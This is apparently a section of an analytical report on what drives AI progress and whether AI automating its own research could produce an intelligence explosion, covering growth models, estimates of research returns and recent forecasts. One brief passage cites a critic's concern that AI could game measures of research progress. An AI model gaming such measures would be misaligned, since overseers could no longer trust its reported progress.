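The views about what drives AI progress differ most over situations that haven't happened yet. The table gives each view's prediction for three of them, assuming that companies keep adding the other inputs at today's pace. The predictions follow from each view's arguments, though few supporters have stated them in these exact terms. The last row covers the mind model that Good and Yudkowsky defended.

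| What drives progress | The chip supply stops growing | Research labour rises tenfold | Power construction stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Progress slows sharply, partly because better algorithms also arrive more slowly | Little change, because experiments are still scarce | Progress slows sharply once existing sites are full |
| Energy | Progress slows, and some power goes unused | Little change, unless researchers find ways to save electricity | Progress slows to the pace at which chips and software become more efficient |
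| Algorithms and data | Progress slows but stays fast | Progress speeds up until good data or checkable tasks run short | Progress slows but stays fast |
| Researchers | Progress slows a little | Progress speeds up several times, especially if the newcomers match the best staff | Progress slows a little |
| Tools and shared knowledge | Progress slows gradually | A modest gain, until something else holds research back | Progress slows gradually, more in industry than in software |
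| Better minds | Progress could still speed up once AI does the research | Progress speeds up, and keeps speeding up if AI supplies the labour | Little effect if AI takes over research first |

Suppose again that training compute grows fourfold a year and software efficiency threefold, and that the chip supply then stops growing. If software efficiency kept improving at the same rate, progress would continue at 44% of its old pace. If software gains came only from experiments, that figure would fall to 7% after three years.

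A halt in power construction would slow AI progress less than a halt in chips, because companies could still put newer chips into existing sites. If computing per watt kept rising 40% a year and software progress held up, effective compute would grow 4.2-fold a year, or 58% of the old pace.

The predicted effect of a tenfold rise in labour depends on the weight given to experiment compute. With σ at 1, research effort rises 3.2 times if labour and compute have equal weights, and 2.2 times if compute has a weight of two-thirds. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay from Interconnects AI, argues that the more agents a company puts to work on a problem, the more of their work is repetition or waste. This corresponds to a low λ in the idea production function. With equal weights and a λ of 0.5, ten times the labour makes software progress only 1.8 times as fast.

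### When AI research would sustain its own acceleration

A single tenfold rise in labour would speed up progress once, whereas an explosion requires continuing improvements in AI to keep increasing labour. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham observe in METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026) that people use the term "recursive self-improvement" for both situations. Some writers apply it to any help AI gives AI research, which already happens, while others reserve it for help strong enough to make growth faster than exponential.

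The idea production function gives an exact condition for the stronger kind. Suppose AI does all the research and experiments are no obstacle. Then

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · L^λ.

When software becomes twice as efficient, a fixed stock of chips can run twice as many AI researchers. So L = c · A, where c depends on the number of chips. Substituting this and dividing by A gives the growth rate of software efficiency:

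g = θ · c^λ · A^(λ − (1 − φ)).

Each doubling of A has two effects on this rate. The extra AI researchers multiply it by 2^λ, and the growing difficulty of finding ideas divides it by 2^(1−φ). Growth speeds up if λ is larger than 1 − φ, which is the same as

r = λ/(1 − φ) > 1.

At exactly 1, software improves by the same percentage every month. Below 1, it keeps improving, but ever more slowly.

The threshold matters less in the early stages than the word "explosion" suggests. Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency after AI takes over research takes a month. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the one before, and ten doublings, or a thousandfold gain, take about six months. If r is 1, they take ten months. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer than the one before, but ten doublings still take only about two years. People would probably find all three astonishing,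 although only the first formally counts as an explosion.

If r is 1.2, the formula taken literally gives infinite efficiency after about nine months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains why this is harder to achieve than such models imply. Growth can become infinite at a fixed date only if the time each trip around the feedback loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. If each new generation of AI instead takes three months to build, and successive generations improve efficiency 2-fold, 4-fold, 8-fold and 16-fold, the total gain after a year is 1,024-fold. Efficiency then grows faster than exponentially but never becomes infinite.

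### What a shortage of experiments does to the threshold

The derivation so far leaves out experiment compute. Ho and Whitfill add it in the simplest way, with σ at 1 and a weight of two-thirds on compute:

F = K^(2/3) · L^(1/3).

If experiment compute (K) stays fixed while the number of AI researchers rises with A, research effort rises only as A^(1/3). This cuts effective returns to a third of r. The condition for an explosion becomes λ/3 > 1 − φ, so r has to be above 3.

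The two-thirds figure comes from an estimate that compute makes up 59–75% of AI companies' research spending. In the rough calculation from Anthropic's accounts, labour's share of research spending was about 20%, which would raise the threshold to 5. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and no value of r is high enough.

Davidson objects that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If doubling software efficiency lets a laboratory run twice as many useful experiments on the same chips, K in effect grows along with L. Research effort then rises in proportion to A, and the threshold returns to 1. So two people can agree on r and still disagree about whether to expect an explosion, because one thinks the relevant experiments will need less compute and the other thinks they have to grow with the largest models.

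Even if AI progress doesn't pass the threshold on fixed chips, it could still accelerate in other ways. *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes two more feedback loops. In one, AI designs better chips, and in the other, it helps produce more of them. These loops would start more gradually because they involve laboratories and factories, but the paper finds that either could drive accelerating progress by itself. Neither could do so if the chip supply really stopped growing.

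### How large r is

Researchers can't observe λ and φ separately, but they can estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson did this in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They collected estimates of how long efficiency took to double in several kinds of AI: about 15 months for image recognition, 4 to 6 months for translation, and only 25 days for one game-playing system.

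For language models, training efficiency doubled about every 8 months, and the cost of running a model of given quality halved about every 3.6 months. The training figure leaves out many improvements made after initial training, and the running-cost figure also reflects cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson therefore chose a rate between the two and assumed that efficiency doubles every 6 months, which is fourfold growth a year. If research staff grow 2.4-fold a year, efficiency doubles r = log 4 / log 2.4, or about 1.6, times for each doubling of staff. Eth and Davidson also argue that new capabilities have added more to AI's usefulness than efficiency has, so efficiency alone may understate progress.

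Tadepalli lists the main estimates, including Davidson and Thomas Houlden's from *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025) and a 2024 estimate from computer chess by Ege Erdil and colleagues. The last column shows each figure divided by three, for the case in which experiment compute is fixed and has a weight of two-thirds.

| Estimate | Evidence | r (range) | Effective returns with fixed experiment compute |
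|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of AI | 1 to 4 | 0.3 to 1.3 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 (0.4 to 3.6) | 0.4 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 (0.53 to 1.12) | 0.28 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 (1.07 to 3.21) | 0.63 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 (0.73 to 2.09) | 0.42 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of running AI models | 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52) | 0.36 |

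Most of the central estimates of r are above 1, but all fall below 1 after the adjustment, so the dispute about experiments matters more than the differences between the estimates.

Ho and Whitfill distrust the data behind all such estimates, including their own. They measured research effort on language models by counting papers on language processing, but language models also use ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which came largely from computer vision. Counting only the staff and chips of AI companies similarly leaves out university research. University inputs have probably grown more slowly, so including them would lower the estimated growth in research effort and raise the estimate of r.

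A different correction, counting both compute and staff as research effort, lowers r. Ho and Whitfill did this for OpenAI and found that since late 2022, compute spending had grown about 3.7-fold a year and staff 2.3-fold. With a two-thirds weight on compute, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency grew about threefold a year, so r was a little below 1 and effective returns were about 0.3.

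They also doubt the equation itself. Economists developed it for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, whereas an explosion would raise research labour by orders of magnitude in a few years. The equation doesn't limit how much research people can do at the same time, so it predicts that infinitely many researchers as good as Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, would make infinite progress in five minutes. In practice, they would have to wait for experiments to finish.

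### An explosion in half of the simulations

Tadepalli objects that the standard equation treats a better researcher as equivalent to a larger number of weaker ones. The equation implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Radford. It also treats a more capable AI as equivalent to many less capable ones.

Tadepalli's model therefore separates efficiency, the amount of work AI does with a given amount of inference compute, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. People do the remaining tasks. The model gives A the exponent 1 − β, so β is the 1 − φ used here. An explosion requires two conditions:

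- efficiency returns: η · λ/(1 − φ) > 1
- capability returns: μ · λ/[(1 − σ)(1 − φ)] > 1

Here, A is the general level of AI technology. η measures how fast efficiency rises with A, and μ measures how fast the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. If η is 1, the efficiency condition is the familiar r > 1. In this model, σ measures how easily one research task can replace another, and must be below 1.

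Neither efficiency gains nor capability gains can sustain an acceleration alone. If only efficiency improves, a company has ever more AI workers but still waits for people to do the tasks that AI can't. AI that only becomes more capable can take on more tasks, but the same number of AI workers has to cover them all.

Tadepalli estimates capability returns from METR's time horizons and the lengths of its test tasks. In the baseline, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. People can then concentrate on what remains. If AI labour were unlimited, automating 90% of the tasks would let research effort rise as much as 370-fold with σ at the baseline of 0.61, but only tenfold under Amdahl's law, where σ is zero. This helps explain why the estimate of capability returns is as high as 3.45.

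Efficiency returns are only 1.07, because efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year in the baseline while research staff grew 2.4-fold. Returns about 6% lower would prevent an explosion. When Tadepalli varied all the inputs, efficiency was weaker than capability in 80% of the simulations. Both conditions held in 49% of all simulations, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%.

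Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The median value of the weaker return was 0.99, so small changes to those ranges would move the result above or below 50%. Faster efficiency progress would change the result more. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, which is the Epoch AI essay's guess for training, efficiency returns would be 2.7.

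The largest omission is experiment compute, which Tadepalli acknowledges leaving out altogether, and it works in the other direction. Using Ho and Whitfill's growth rates and weights with Tadepalli's efficiency figure would cut the efficiency returns from 1.07 to about 0.27. Efficiency would then have to grow more than 30-fold a year for an explosion, unless better software also reduced the compute that experiments need.

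Research is also never fully automated in the model, and AI that surpasses the best human researchers is represented only as an efficiency gain. The 49% is therefore probably too low if superhuman research taste matters most.

### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

Ramez Naam is much more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he agrees that AI is already helping to improve itself, but estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects AI to progress faster than nearly any other technology.

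Naam uses the model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham, Whitfill and colleagues. The model breaks the feedback loop into links, such as the effect of better models on the pace of algorithmic progress, and combines them into one measure of the loop's strength. On a scale where 1 is just enough to sustain the loop, Naam's estimate corresponds to 0.1–0.2. In a simplified loop with a strength of 0.2, a gain of 10 units leads to 2 more, then 0.4 more, and so on, approaching a total of 12.5. At a strength of 1, each further gain would also be 10 units.

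Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, gives four reasons for Naam's conclusion. OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research. Each gain in AI capability speeds up research by less than the last. Keeping up the pace takes exponentially more compute and money. Finally, there was no sign that AI progress had sped up.

The fact that AI can only do short tasks is good evidence that it can't yet replace researchers, but this could change quickly if the length of those tasks keeps growing. The rising cost of progress is weaker evidence against an explosion than it seems, because an explosion depends on whether AI adds research labour faster than new ideas get harder to find. Smith reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also found that each unit of AI progress costs more than the last, and that ideas in AI research are probably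 getting harder to find. That means φ is below 1, which nearly everyone in this debate assumes. Ideas in chip design also got harder to find, yet r was about 5.

The main reply to Naam comes from Whitfill and Cunningham, two of the people who built the model. They had written in July that their suggested values for its parameters were "very loose" and a first draft. They are least sure how much a more capable AI model speeds up algorithmic progress, and an explosion depends on that link more than any other. They considered several reasons why an acceleration might fade, including shortages of data, training compute and experiments, but found none convincing enough to rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

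Their reply shows that the model can't yet establish that the loop is too weak, but not that the loop is strong enough. Naam also calls for better data and says he could be wrong. METR has since estimated that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, which undermines his claim that there was no acceleration, at least for that company and for well-specified tasks.

### What today's forecasts assume

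The shortest timelines come from extrapolating METR's estimate. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. It would compound because better models speed up researchers more, and the researchers then improve the models sooner. The extrapolation assumes that METR is right about AI's share of the acceleration and that no new bottleneck appears.

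A doubled pace doesn't show that r is high enough for an explosion. If every researcher became ten times faster and then stayed at that speed, progress would jump and later slow down as ideas got harder to find. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, as Cotra assumes, then with chips held fixed the acceleration would sustain itself only if r were above 2.

But a year of extremely fast progress doesn't require a self-sustaining loop, because companies are still adding chips, and research labour can grow faster than software efficiency while AI is taking over tasks from people. Cotra's forecast could therefore come true even if r is too low for the acceleration to last.

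In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI will probably replace human AI researchers in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows it down. They belong to the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*. They count researchers as replaced when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

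They reached similar dates in several ways:

- Continuing the recent rise in models' research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs.
- Extending the growth in how much Anthropic staff say AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028.
- Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated gives late 2027.
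- Keeping only the runs of their own model that match METR's estimate gives a median of February 2027.

The agreement among the four methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all rely heavily on information about one company, Anthropic. If a change in training methods caused most of Anthropic's acceleration, all four forecasts would be too early.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also relies on METR, but his main argument comes from mathematics. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he says that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence "at least the better part of a decade" away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

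Patel concedes that AI has been much better at solving well-defined mathematical problems than at asking important new questions. He thinks this matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand why a result is true, whereas an AI company mainly wants a method that makes training cheaper or models smarter, even if nobody can explain why it works. He expects persistence and wide knowledge of neighbouring fields to lead to many such methods. As an example, he cites AI researcher Sholto Douglas's argument that people could have invented the Transformer two years earlier.

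One critic replied that the hard part is finding a measure of progress that AI can't game. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel answers that several already exist. Researchers can check how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on text written before 1700 can work out general relativity. He adds that methods invented for one measure often help with others, as the Transformer did.

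These measures make AI research more like mathematics than biology, but Lean can check a proof on an ordinary computer, while testing an idea that helps only large models takes a large training run. Patel's forecast therefore assumes that AI can find enough improvements through tests that use little compute, or that companies will have enough chips for the larger tests. He expects as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

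Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts this step. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a discussion that Patel hosted on November 27, Erdil gave a 10–20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance of an explosion by 2029 above 50%.

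Erdil attributes most of the gap to the question of whether feedback from better AI could run for many orders of magnitude on a fixed pool of chips and a roughly fixed amount of data that AI didn't write. This would require AI to use those resources far more efficiently, and he thinks the evidence is too weak to be confident that it could. Kokotajlo thinks research is close to full automation, and that weaknesses such as AI's need for so many training examples would disappear quickly once it is automated.

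Erdil's two figures are consistent. If software can sustain the loop alone, full automation could come very soon, but if it can't, progress has to wait for more chips and data, which could take well over a decade. Even so, he and Kokotajlo agreed that their probabilities weren't hugely different and that either one is high enough to require serious preparation.

### How past forecasts have done

Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, did badly, as did the general public. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

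The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026. It had reached $100 billion by July, by Todd's count. Todd had been more optimistic than most, but his forecast for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, was also far too low. He predicted a best score of 32% by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September.

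Scores like these show which forecasters were wrong, but not why. Other forecasters explained their reasoning in more detail, and some of their mistakes were about the inputs to AI progress.

In 2023, Vinding forecast a slowdown, assuming that progress needed ever larger training runs and more high-quality text. Anyone who treated these as the limit would have expected too little progress, because developers found other uses for their compute.

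Forecasters also underestimated how much research labour AI would supply. Lifland and colleagues now infer from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. In August, their model at the AI Futures Project gave this less than a 4% chance, even with its most aggressive settings. If METR has overestimated AI's contribution, the model was less wrong than it seems. Lifland and colleagues have several ideas about what went wrong but no firm conclusion.

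Patel made a related mistake about data and learning. For a year and a half, he argued that AI's inability to learn on the job, as people do, would limit its usefulness. He still thinks so for most jobs, and points out that GPT-6 can't edit his videos. But he changed his mind about AI research after seeing how far AI had got in mathematics without that ability, because he thinks AI research has many of the same easily checked goals.

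Forecasts that extrapolated an old trend were also too low. Someone who expected time horizons to keep growing at their 2019–2025 pace would have missed the recent speed-up. The old trend combined the effects of chips, researchers and better methods, and nothing in it indicated that one of them was about to grow faster.

These errors are a good reason to distrust forecasts that a particular shortage will soon stop progress. They are much weaker evidence about a software intelligence explosion, because nearly all the inputs grew quickly during the period Todd scored. Forecasters underestimated what companies could do with more chips, money and AI labour. An explosion would require AI to keep speeding up its own progress with no additional chips, and no forecast has yet been tested under those conditions.

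Some predictions can be checked soon. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expects that by the end of that year, AI will be able to beat any game sold on Steam, the largest online store for computer games, and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.
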